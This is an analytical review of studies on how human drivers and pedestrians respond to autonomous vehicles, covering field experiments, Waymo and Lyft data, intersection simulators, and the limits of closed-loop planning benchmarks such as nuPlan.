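In the Texas experiment, drivers could react only to how the car ahead moved, because they didn't know what was controlling it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the difference appeared only when drivers could recognise the AV, so it came from what they believed about AVs. An AV usually both moves and looks different from a human-driven car. An experiment has to vary these separately to show which one people are responding to.

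If people respond only to how the autonomous vehicle moves, a model can predict their responses using the vehicle's path, and it can learn from how people respond to human drivers who move the same way. If people respond to whether the car is autonomous, they will react differently to the same path depending on whether the car has a lidar on its roof. Their responses could also change after a news story about a crash, even if the vehicle drives exactly as before.

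The training data for Waymo's research model may include some of drivers' responses to a car they think is an AV, but none of their responses to the AV's own driving. Safety drivers recorded the data by driving cars fitted with sensors, and other drivers could already have been treating those cars as AVs.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, made the same car look either automated or human-driven while keeping its motion the same. One professional driver drove the Toyota Prius along a quiet Dutch road at the same set speeds in both conditions. For the "AV" runs, the team put a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. The researchers had shown participants pictures of both versions beforehand, so everyone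 knew which was which.

Each of the 18 participants made ten runs in their own car. At the start of each run, they sat parked with a hand raised while the Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour, and lowered the hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. This measured their critical gap, the smallest they would accept. They then followed the Prius for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

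Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposed AV than in front of the human-driven version. Their headway when following did not differ significantly, although about half kept further back from the AV. The way they began to overtake and the sideways distance they left did not differ significantly either. Soni and colleagues suggest that a driver behind another car controls the distance, whereas a driver who pulls in ahead relies on the other car to react. This would give people more reason to change their behaviour in front of an AV than behind it.

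The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody pulled out, so the gaps are stated intentions, although people gave them while watching a real car. All 18 participants were men, and most worked in science or engineering. Participants could also see a human driver and said this reassured them that someone would take over if the automation failed, whereas a passenger in a robotaxi usually can't take over.

The order of the runs is also a problem. Each of the 18 people started with a practice run with the human-driven version, then made three more runs with it. The analysis seems to include the practice runs, because it has 69 gaps for that version and three runs per person would give at most 54. If people were more cautious on their first attempt, including it would make the gaps in front of the human driver look larger.

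*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) varied the recognisability and driving style of AVs in a driving simulator. When drivers merged in front of recognisable AVs, their critical gap was larger if the AVs drove aggressively than if they drove defensively. So drivers take account of how labelled AVs behave, and the label alone doesn't make them bold. Soni and colleagues describe a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues that found no difference in behaviour on highways when AVs were clearly marked.

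The way an automated vehicle moves can affect the comfort and attention of drivers behind it, as well as their spacing. In *Car-Following Behavior of Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed-Flow Traffic*, a simulator study, 72 people drove behind automated vehicles with three control settings. Most preferred the setting that kept speed changes from growing from one car to the next, but it could also distract them. A driver who pays less attention behind a smoothly moving vehicle may react late when it brakes hard, and this wouldn't show up in average headway.

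### Following Waymo's and Lyft's vehicles on public roads

Public recordings avoid the artificial setting of a track. Wen and colleagues (2022) compared following behaviour in Waymo's data and found that human drivers kept shorter time headways behind the AV. The data contained only 264 cases of a human driver following an AV, so the AV's effect is difficult to separate from those of road, speed and driving style.

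Zhang, Masoud and Masoud reached a similar conclusion from Lyft's data in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*. Lyft's 23 AVs drove a fixed route in Palo Alto from October 2019 to March 2020. The researchers compared drivers following those AVs with drivers following human-driven cars in the same recordings and in NGSIM, a US government collection filmed in 2005 and 2006. The median headway was 1.38 seconds behind an AV and 2.48 seconds behind a human driver.

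More than a second is a large difference, but the two groups differ in many ways besides the vehicle in front. The AVs were recorded only in the right-hand lane of urban roads, while the comparison data included two freeways, and some of it was about 14 years older. Zhang and colleagues included road type, lane and data source in their statistical model and found no significant effect from any of them. However, they had cut the data to 25 observations for each combination of conditions, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

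The reported averages are also inconsistent. Behind AVs, the mean is 0.41 seconds, the median is 1.38 and the variance is 0.31, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.56. The mean and median of any set of numbers are at most one standard deviation apart, but these are 0.97 seconds apart. The figures for human-driven lead vehicles have the same problem. Some of the numbers may be on a different scale, but the size of the effect is unknown until somebody resolves the inconsistency.

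The researchers also had to guess whether each driver had noticed the AV. If a driver's headway changed without a recent change in the AV's speed, they took that as the moment of recognition and kept only the data that came after it. If they found no such change, they assumed the driver had known from the start, so a driver who never looked at the roof sensors would still count as knowingly following an AV.

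### Cutting in ahead of the Waymo vehicle

If people change their behaviour mainly when they are in front of an AV, the change should be easier to find in cut-ins, where a driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 Waymo recordings, each 9.1 seconds long, for cut-ins by human drivers. They found 706 ahead of the Waymo vehicle and 3,172 ahead of human drivers within 75 metres of it.

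When a car cut in ahead of a Waymo vehicle, the median gap between its rear bumper and the Waymo vehicle's front bumper was 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres when a car cut in ahead of a human driver. Gaps were measured at the moment the entering car crossed into the lane. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 5.76\times10^{-8}$), but the two groups overlap heavily. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo vehicle would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

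Cars also cut in ahead of the Waymo vehicle at higher speeds, with a median of 51.7 kilometres per hour, against 37.7 for those cutting in ahead of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour. The median distance was 7.51 metres for the 291 remaining cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle and 9.25 metres for the 1,007 ahead of human drivers, so most of the difference remained when the speeds were similar.

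The medians suggest that drivers simply squeeze in closer ahead of an AV, but the full distribution shows something else.

| Gap at entry | Ahead of the Waymo vehicle | Ahead of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Both the shortest, most dangerous gaps and the longest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo vehicle. If drivers were exploiting a vehicle they expected to give way, the shortest gaps should have become more common. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents gaps under 5 metres from lasting.

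Measurement error might also contribute. Waymo has accurate figures for its own vehicle's position and length, but has to estimate those of other cars, some of them far away or partly hidden. Random errors in the measured gaps ahead of human drivers would make both very short and very long gaps look more common than they are.

A more basic difficulty is that the gaps drivers accept depend on the gaps they are offered. Let $f(g)$ be how often a driver has an opening that would leave a gap of $g$ metres, and $A(g)$ the probability that the driver takes it. Then the share of observed cut-ins with gap $g$ is

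$$\frac{f(g)\,A(g)}{\sum_{g'} f(g')\,A(g')}$$

Only $A$ describes the drivers' willingness to cut in. In this invented example, $A$ is the same for both kinds of vehicle, and only the openings differ.

| Gap | Chance that a driver takes it | Ahead of human drivers: offered, taken | Ahead of the AV: offered, taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 10% | 50, 5 | 10, 1 |
| 8 m | 50% | 20, 10 | 60, 30 |
| 12 m | 90% | 30, 27 | 30, 27 |

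The drivers in the example treat both vehicles identically, but the median gap they accept is 12 metres ahead of human drivers and 8 metres ahead of the AV. Gaps of 4 metres make up 12% of cut-ins ahead of human drivers and 2% of those ahead of the AV. The Waymo data also have a shorter median gap and fewer very short gaps ahead of the AV.

The openings ahead of the Waymo vehicle probably differ from those ahead of human-driven cars. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, link its safety record in following other cars to the headways and standstill spacing it keeps. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves more room ahead and that this could produce the shorter accepted gaps. To separate this explanation from a change in how drivers behave around the vehicle, a study would also need to record the openings that drivers rejected.

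The number of cut-ins also can't show whether drivers single out AVs. The paper counts cut-ins per recording and finds about 4.5 times as many ahead of human drivers as ahead of the Waymo vehicle. But each recording contains one Waymo vehicle and often many human-driven ones. A fair comparison would count cut-ins per vehicle and per minute, where drivers have similar gaps to cut into.

#### Was the gap opening or closing?

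A gap of 7 metres is much more dangerous if the car behind is catching up than if the entering car is pulling away, and the paper contradicts itself about which car was faster. It defines relative speed as the entering car's speed minus that of the vehicle behind, and reports a median of +6.9 kilometres per hour ahead of the Waymo vehicle, which means the entering car was usually faster. But it also states that relative speed was zero or negative in 91.4% of these cases, and that the Waymo vehicle was at least as fast as the entering car. Both can't be true with the same definition, since a positive median means that at least half the values are positive.

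A later worked example in the paper subtracts in the opposite order. Under that definition, a negative value means that the entering car is faster, so in about nine cases out of ten it was pulling away from the AV. The "closing speed" that the paper treats as a sign of exploitation would then be the speed at which the gap was growing.

This would make the result much less alarming. A car that is 6.9 kilometres per hour faster adds about 1.9 metres to the gap each second, so a gap of 7.58 metres becomes 9.5 metres after one second. Ahead of human drivers, the median difference was 3.8 kilometres per hour, which adds about 1.1 metres a second. If these speed differences held, the two median gaps would be equal after about 2.3 seconds. Drivers who are pulling away can also safely accept a smaller gap. The speed-matched check doesn't account for this, because it matched only the speed of the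 vehicle behind.

Other measurements look odd too. The median minimum distance over the whole lane change is 12.1 metres ahead of the Waymo vehicle, larger than the median gap at entry, even though the smallest distance during a lane change can't exceed the distance at entry. One of the two figures may be the distance between the cars' centres. The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5, while the one in the worked example took 2.5 seconds. The detector may have caught only part of some lane changes.

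It is also unclear from the data why drivers cut in. The paper suggests that some knowingly exploit the AV, while others unconsciously accept less space because it brakes reliably. But a driver might also have cut in to reach the next exit, without noticing that the car was an AV. The paper recommends an extra buffer of at least 2 metres in such situations. This may be a sensible precaution, but if the buffer means leaving more room ahead, it will also create more openings to cut into.

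### Who goes first at a junction

A simulator can start every driver in the same situation. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025), 50 licensed drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and used a real steering wheel and pedals to cross a four-way junction with yield signs. An AV adjusted its approach so that both vehicles arrived at about the same time. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and analyses its data further.

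The AV came in three versions. One always yielded and one never did, regardless of who had the right of way. The third, the "contingent" AV, used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to judge when it should cross. The third version matters because researchers usually study drivers' reactions with pre-programmed AVs that don't react to the driver, as Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*.

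When the right of way was ambiguous, the human went first in 3 of 50 trials with the AV that never yielded, 36 of 49 with the AV that always yielded, and 30 of 50 with the contingent AV. The combined counts for the other scenarios show how much right of way mattered.

| AV's behaviour | Human went first when the AV had right of way | When right of way was ambiguous | When the human had right of way |
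|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |
| Contingent | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |

The AV's fixed rule explains most of the contrast between the top and bottom rows. If a vehicle never yields, a person can go first only by getting there sooner or forcing a near-collision. So we can infer little from the 3 of 50 result about how willing people were to go, only that they didn't drive into the AV. In the 70 trials where the AV took the human's right of way, the human had little choice but to wait.

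Drivers could always cross ahead of the AV that always yielded, so who went first reflected the drivers' choices. When the right of way was unclear, 13 of 49 still let the AV go first, perhaps because they did not realise it would wait or did not trust it. When the AV had the right of way, 72% went ahead of it, nearly as many as when the right of way was unclear. They may have been taking advantage of it, or they may simply have gone because it had plainly slowed to let them through.

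Encounters with the contingent AV are the closest to real ones, but their results are the hardest to interpret. Human drivers went first more often when they had the right of way, which could reflect their own behaviour, the AV's imitation of human drivers, or both. In the ambiguous scenario, the difference between 73% with the AV that always yielded and 60% with the contingent AV could be due to chance in samples of this size.

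#### Response maps

A count of who went first leaves out how the driver used the pedals on the way. Broaddus and colleagues modelled this with a response map, a function from the recent positions of both vehicles to the driver's acceleration or braking. It is a simple estimate of how people respond to what the AV does, one that doesn't assume they choose the best possible action. Let $x_h$ hold the human-driven car's positions over a 3-second window that ends half a second ago, to allow for reaction time, and let $x_{av}$ hold the AV's. The map is

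$$u_h = w_h^{\top}x_h + w_{av}^{\top}x_{av} + b$$

where $u_h$ is the driver's input, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration, and the weights $w_h$ and $w_{av}$ and the constant $b$ come from the data. The researchers fitted a separate map for each combination of scenario, AV type and who crossed first, if there were enough trials.

In 19 of the 31 maps, drivers braked as the AV came near and accelerated once it cleared the junction. The maps also differed by AV type. In one scenario where the AV crossed first, drivers braked near the yielding and contingent AVs but accelerated near the one that never yielded, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. In the ambiguous scenario, drivers facing the yielding AV accelerated early, then braked and waited, while those facing the other two held back from the start.

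This shows that the driver's pedal use depends on how the AV moves, but the comparison between AV types has a selection problem. These maps include only the trials in which the AV went first. In the ambiguous scenario, that happened in 47 of the 50 trials with the AV that never yielded, but in only 13 of the 49 with the AV that always yielded, where the drivers hesitated when they could have gone. The two maps may differ partly because they describe different kinds of drivers.

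The test of accuracy is also lenient. Broaddus and colleagues compare the mean squared errors of the 31 maps, all below 1, with a maximum of 4, but inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a model that always predicted no pedal use would have an error of at most 1. Most of the maps did much better than that, but the two worst had errors of 0.63 and 0.59, which means they were off by nearly 0.8 on a typical prediction. At 20 frames a second, each map may have around 240 weights, and some groups contained fewer than ten trials.

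### From one encounter to a habit

The experiments give good evidence that drivers respond to an AV's motion during an encounter, and weaker evidence that they also respond to the fact that it is an AV. They provide much less evidence about long-run adaptation, though a few results show behaviour shifting during a single session.

Before the last three AV runs, Soni and colleagues gave half the participants a written statement that the vehicle drove very safely and could predict other road users accurately. The others read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. Among those who read the positive statement, the average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, or from about 98 to 84 metres at the speed of the approaching car. This group also pulled back in with a shorter headway after overtaking, 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. The negative statement made no significant difference.

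The car drove the same way before and after people read a short text, so the text seems to have been enough to change how close they were willing to get. This suggests that an AV's reputation could make drivers bolder even if they have never encountered one. But the two groups already differed by 2.1 seconds before they read anything, which is more than the change that followed, and the positive group had only nine people.

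Over successive encounters, drivers who followed the AV for a while before overtaking it also left less headway when they pulled back in. Those who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend. Both the shrinking headway and the effect of the statement happened within one visit to a test road, so they may have worn off by the next day.

AVs can also change how people drive without interacting with them directly. In British simulator research by Gouy and colleagues, summarised by Soni and colleagues, people who drove beside platoons of automated vehicles left shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead. They may have been copying the short gaps within the platoon. If this also happens on real roads, AVs could change how human drivers behave towards each other, and a comparison group of human drivers in the same traffic would no longer show how people drive without AVs.

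The Waymo recordings can't show whether drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix have since become bolder. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so the 2026 cut-in study measures drivers from a time when few had met many robotaxis. Repeating the study with later recordings could begin to answer this, but the analysts would also need to track how much room the AV leaves, since a software update could change the gaps drivers accept even if the drivers themselves hadn't changed. Soni and colleagues call for longer field tests. None of these experiments or recordings followed the same drivers, or the traffic of one city, as AVs became common.

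## How badly does a predictor that is accurate on recordings do when people can react?

Pedestrians and drivers respond to how a vehicle moves, which depends partly on its predictor. The same people will therefore behave differently if the vehicle uses a different predictor. A recording can't reproduce this difference, because the actions in it are fixed.

On the invented street, pedestrians cross 90% of the time if a vehicle brakes and 10% of the time if it holds its speed. In the recordings, human drivers braked for 30% of pedestrians, so 34% crossed. Suppose predictor A always forecasts a 34% chance of crossing, predictor B always forecasts 80%, and the planner brakes whenever the forecast is above 50%.

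| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of crossing | 34% | 80% |
| Share who crossed in the recordings | 34% | 34% |
| Error on the recordings | 0 points | 46 points |
| What the vehicle does | Holds its speed | Brakes |
| Share who cross in front of it | 10% | 90% |
| Error while driving | 24 points | 10 points |

Predictor A is perfect on the recordings and predictor B is badly wrong, but B is more accurate when each predictor's forecasts steer a vehicle. The pedestrians follow the same habits in both columns, and only the vehicle's action differs, because of the forecast.

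Accurate predictions while driving don't guarantee good driving either. On this street, a forecast of a 10% chance that a person steps out would come true because the vehicle would hold its speed, and a forecast of 90% would come true because it would brake. But with the 10% forecast, one person in ten would step out in front of a vehicle that isn't slowing.

Planners can also rank differently in simulated driving than they do on recordings. nuPlan, a public benchmark, tests planners on scenes from recorded traffic. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path for the ego vehicle matches what the human driver did, and its closed-loop score measures how well the planner drives in simulation. *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reported that a learned planner called Urban Driver scored 76 in open loop and 44 in closed loop.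 PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, scored 44 in open loop and 92 in closed loop. The method with the highest open-loop score, 86, received the centre line of the route but no information about other road users.

Those scores are for the ego vehicle's own path, and people's reactions are only one reason for the reversal. A planner that imitates a human driver can also drift a little further from the human's path at each step, until it reaches situations that weren't in its training data.

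### Eight predictors in one simulator

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) first measured the mismatch between a predictor's accuracy on recordings and its performance when other road users can react. They attributed most of the mismatch to a "dynamics gap". In a recording, the ego vehicle moves the same way whatever the predictor forecasts, but on the road its movement depends on the forecasts, and other road users respond to that movement.

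The researchers used SUMMIT, a simulator of dense city traffic with maps of real places. The ego vehicle followed a 50-metre route among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians who could respond to it. They first recorded nearly 60,000 scenarios in SUMMIT and trained the predictors on 80% of them, so the recorded test and the driving test used the same kind of simulated road users. Predictors trained on real streets might have done badly in the simulator because it was unfamiliar.

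In each experiment, the autonomous vehicle drove 50 scenarios with each of eight predictors. Two assumed constant velocity or constant acceleration, two looked up similar paths from the past, and four were neural networks. Another two predictors were too slow to drive with.

Tran and colleagues used two planners that controlled only the vehicle's speed. The simpler one, RVO, treats each forecast as certain and picks a speed that avoids a collision. DESPOT searches through many possible futures and allows for uncertainty and for the effects of the vehicle's own actions. The driving score was the mean of safety (how rarely anyone was within a metre of the vehicle), average speed and smoothness, each rescaled so that the worst result counted as 0 and the best as 1. The score is therefore relative to the other results.

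In the main experiment, every predictor made the same number of forecasts, however long they took to compute. Average displacement error (ADE) on the recordings had no significant relationship with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, the vehicle tended to drive better when it used predictors with larger errors on the recordings, though not reliably. When the researchers measured ADE while the vehicle was driving, lower error was associated with better driving for both planners.

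#### Where 77% and 70% come from

Tran and colleagues report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the inconsistency between recorded accuracy and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT. These are shares of a correlation. Let $r_{\text{rec}}$ be the correlation across predictors between error on recordings and driving score, and $r_{\text{drive}}$ the same correlation with error measured while driving. A perfect guide to driving would have a correlation of −1, since less error would always mean better driving. The share is then

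$$\frac{r_{\text{rec}} - r_{\text{drive}}}{r_{\text{rec}} - (-1)}$$

The correlations below are worked back from the differences that the researchers published.

| Planner | $r_{\text{rec}}$ | $r_{\text{drive}}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVO | 0.00 | −0.77 | 0.77 / 1.00 = 77.0% |
| DESPOT | +0.65 | −0.51 | 1.16 / 1.65 = 70.3% |

The 77% share overlaps with the shares of other factors, so those factors can account for more than the remaining 23%. With RVO, scoring several forecast paths instead of one improved the correlation by 0.70, almost as much as the 0.77 from measuring error while driving. The contributions of the four factors the researchers examined add up to 1.42 with RVO, where the total is 1.00, and to 1.97 with DESPOT, where the total is 1.65.

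Eight predictors are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around −0.77 runs from −0.96 to −0.14, and the one around −0.51 runs from −0.89 to +0.30, which includes zero. These intervals are too narrow, because several of the predictors are closely related. Social LSTM, for example, is a version of LSTM that also considers nearby road users.

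The dynamics gap includes more than people's reactions. A vehicle that drives more slowly reaches each junction later and meets different people there, even if nobody responds to it. The correlation could also arise because driving affects prediction error. If a poor predictor makes the vehicle repeatedly brake and release, the people around it may become harder to predict.

The experiment is good evidence that the predictor with the lowest error on recordings may not lead to the best driving. It only roughly indicates how much of this mismatch comes from people reacting. Because the main result concerns rankings, it also doesn't show how many metres of accuracy a predictor will lose on the road.

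#### Slow predictors

An accurate predictor can still make the vehicle drive badly if it is slow. Tran and colleagues tested this with DESPOT by changing how much computing time the planner had for each 0.03-second step of the simulation. The planner had about as much time at 30 Hz as it would on a real road, while at 1 Hz the simulator waited a full second for each step.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score at 30 Hz | Driving score at 1 Hz |
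|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LaneGCN (neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

Constant velocity led LaneGCN by 0.116 at 30 Hz but by only 0.019 at 1 Hz, so about five-sixths of its lead at 30 Hz came from faster computation. One LaneGCN forecast takes up most of a 30 Hz step, which leaves DESPOT little time to search. Faster chips would reduce this handicap. But even with a full second per step, LaneGCN, which uses the map and the surrounding traffic, did no better than assuming that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity.

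### Does a better forecast lead to better driving?

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, used indoor robots to test whether error measured while driving also works as a score with real people. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks at tables in a 3.5-metre-square workspace while a robot moved between the tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The analysis covered 80 people, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse.

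Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements. One ignored people, one assumed they would stand still, and one assumed they would keep moving at a constant velocity. Another used a neural network, and the last used a planner called CoHAN, which assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other.

At both sites, lower prediction error went with lower productivity for the people, and for the people and robot together. People moved more smoothly when the error was lower, but they didn't report significantly less discomfort. The robot that ignored people reached its own goals fastest. So prediction error measured live, among people who could react, was a poor guide to how well the robot worked with them. The robots were slow and the room was cramped, and the result may not hold for cars, which people can't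 safely ignore.

CoHAN's error also depended heavily on the site. In Michigan it averaged 1.51 metres, the largest of the four prediction methods, but in Toulouse it averaged only 0.95 metres, almost the smallest. The Michigan robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227. A measure of who moved to avoid collisions showed that people did less than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, but the sites differed in other ways too. Trautman's cafeteria robot relied on people cooperating much more than they did at either site.

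Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared forecasting error with driving scores across 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. For each of three learned predictors, scenes with larger errors tended to have better driving scores, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. SUMMIT compared different predictors, whereas this study compared scenes for the same predictor. Speed could explain some of the correlation, because in slow traffic a forecast can miss by only a metre or two, but the vehicle also gets a low score for efficiency.

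Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes. Higher scores go with better driving, but the correlation is only 0.18 to 0.27, which accounts for about 3% to 7% of the variation in driving performance between scenes. The paper doesn't specify whether the surrounding road users reacted to the ego vehicle, so this can't be counted as a test of reactions.

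A more direct test is to give planners perfect forecasts and see whether they drive better. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) did this with planners that combine prediction and planning, using 1,118 mostly routine nuPlan scenes and 80 harder ones with jaywalkers, parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic. These are the scores out of 100 for three of the planners in simulated traffic that could react.

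| Planner | Routine: own forecasts | Routine: perfect | Routine: none | Hard: own forecasts | Hard: perfect | Hard: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |

Every planner did worse without forecasts, so the planners were using them. But perfect forecasts raised their scores by at most 1.4 points in routine scenes and lowered them in hard ones. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given a perfect forecast but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast. The planners may have adapted to the errors of their usual predictors during training, so that perfect forecasts were unlike the inputs they had learned to handle.

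Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the weakness to the paths that planners consider. Even a perfect forecast helps little if every candidate path is bad. When they gave a rule-based planner up to 60 candidate paths, including lane changes, its score in the hard scenes rose from 41.9 to 63.7, even though it still assumed that everyone else would keep a constant velocity.

In these tests, though, a "perfect" forecast of a car was a perfect forecast of a simple formula.

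### Who does the reacting in a simulator?

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe how nuPlan works. Its scenes come from 1,282 hours of traffic in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, which the team recorded from cars with human drivers. In its non-reactive mode, the planner drives while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. In its reactive mode, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead:

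$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\bigl(1 - (v/v_0)^4 - (g^*/g)^2\bigr)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed on an empty road, $a$ its maximum acceleration and $g$ the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap $g^*$ grows with speed and with how quickly the car is catching up. The exponent, usually 4, controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its target speed. The car speeds up until it reaches that speed, unless it gets too close to the car ahead.

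Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 metres per second, wants to travel at 15, can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared and wants a 17-metre gap to the vehicle ahead. With a 34-metre gap, the driver accelerates at about 0.55 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed, the driver brakes at about 2.1 metres per second squared, which is a believable reaction.

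But an IDM car reacts only to what is ahead of it in its own lane. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that it can't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. If the ego vehicle signals and edges towards a gap, the IDM car neither makes room nor speeds up to close the gap. This simulated traffic therefore can't show whether a real driver would have let the ego vehicle in.

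Pedestrians and cyclists don't react even in nuPlan's reactive mode. They repeat their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered them "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". If a pedestrian in the recording crossed because the human driver slowed down, the simulated pedestrian will still cross when the planner doesn't slow down. nuPlan's "reactive" score therefore doesn't measure how well a system copes with pedestrians' reactions.

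### Simulated drivers that learn from recordings

Researchers have begun to replace IDM cars with learned ones, often using SMART, which generates each road user's next small movement from everyone's earlier movements. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests a planner in recorded, IDM and SMART traffic, and notes that SMART can behave more like people because it learned from human driving.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) puts another kind of car driven by a learned model into nuPlan. These cars can nudge around an obstacle, change lanes and give way at junctions. The scores below are for nuPlan's harder test scenes.

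| Planner | Among IDM cars | Among learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed beat PlanTF by 15 points among IDM cars but lost to it by 6 among learned ones. The last row suggests that the IDM cars were part of the problem, since they often got in the way of a path a person had driven on the real road.

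However, learned planners may also have an unfair advantage when the cars around them are controlled by learned models, because both imitate human drivers and each tends to do what the other saw in training. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identifies a further bias in the scoring. Some benchmark rules reward a planner for staying close to what the human driver did, which penalises planners that drive well in a different way, even among IDM cars.

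A planner can also overfit to one kind of simulated driver. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a planner by driving it among copies of itself, then tested it in 1,000 difficult scenes with eight kinds of traffic. It scored 59.5 among drivers trained the same way, 45.1 among IDM cars and 37.1 among recorded ones. It caused almost no collisions with drivers trained the same way, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and did not steadily improve, even after 100 billion steps of simulated driving. Here, too, pedestrians and cyclists only repeated their recorded movements.

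#### Do the learned drivers react realistically?

Tests of simulated traffic usually measure how closely it resembles recordings, and they often let one model control every vehicle, including the AV. Because the model also plans the AV's motion, it can move the other vehicles out of the AV's way. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes control of the AV away from the model and gives the AV a new path, such as a different turn or an unexpected stop, in 2,636 nuPlan scenes. It then counts how many simulated vehicles run into the AV through their own fault.

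When SMART controlled everyone, there were 0.0125 such collisions per scene. When the AV followed its own path, there were 0.1419, about 11 times as many. Part of this increase is because the researchers picked AV paths that would force others to react. If the other vehicles had repeated their recorded movements, 83% of the scenes would have contained a collision with the AV. SMART avoided most of these collisions, so it does react, but there was still about one collision for every seven scenes.

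A refined version of SMART matched the recordings more closely but reacted slightly worse. A close match to recordings therefore doesn't reliably show how a simulated driver will respond when the AV does something new.

Results also vary widely between tests. The cars in nuPlan-R are based on a model called Nexus. Peng and colleagues reported that the original Nexus collided with the ego vehicle in 1.75% of cases. *AutoWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports collision rates for Nexus of 34.5 and 38.3 with two different planners, while its own model had rates of 10.5 and 13.1. The two papers may count collisions differently, but a developer choosing simulated traffic would need to know which figure to trust.

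None of these papers compares the simulated responses with how people responded to an AV on a real road. Collision counts don't measure how realistic the responses are, because a simulated driver who always gave way to the AV would score very well even on a street where real drivers would keep going. The nuPlan recordings show people responding to a human driver, so a model that reproduced them perfectly could still mispredict how people respond to a robotaxi.

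A company with a robotaxi fleet could run the missing test. It would take recordings of its vehicles driving themselves, start simulated people from the same positions, move the simulated AV along its real path, and check whether the simulated people did what the real people did. The recordings should come from a software version that the model wasn't trained on, because developers mainly use simulators to test software that hasn't driven on public roads yet.

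### Simulated people with fixed habits

Closed-loop simulation replaces the human drivers' policy $\pi$ with the AV's, but leaves the response $r$ as the formula or training data defined it. The simulation can capture reactions within an encounter if $r$ is realistic, but not long-run adaptation, which changes $r$.

The scenes are also too short for habits to form. Those in ReactSim-Bench last 9 seconds, and the simulated drivers have no memory of earlier scenes. IDM cars respond to the gap ahead regardless of whether the vehicle in front is a robotaxi or a delivery van, so they can't represent the Dutch drivers who accepted smaller gaps in front of a car labelled as self-driving.

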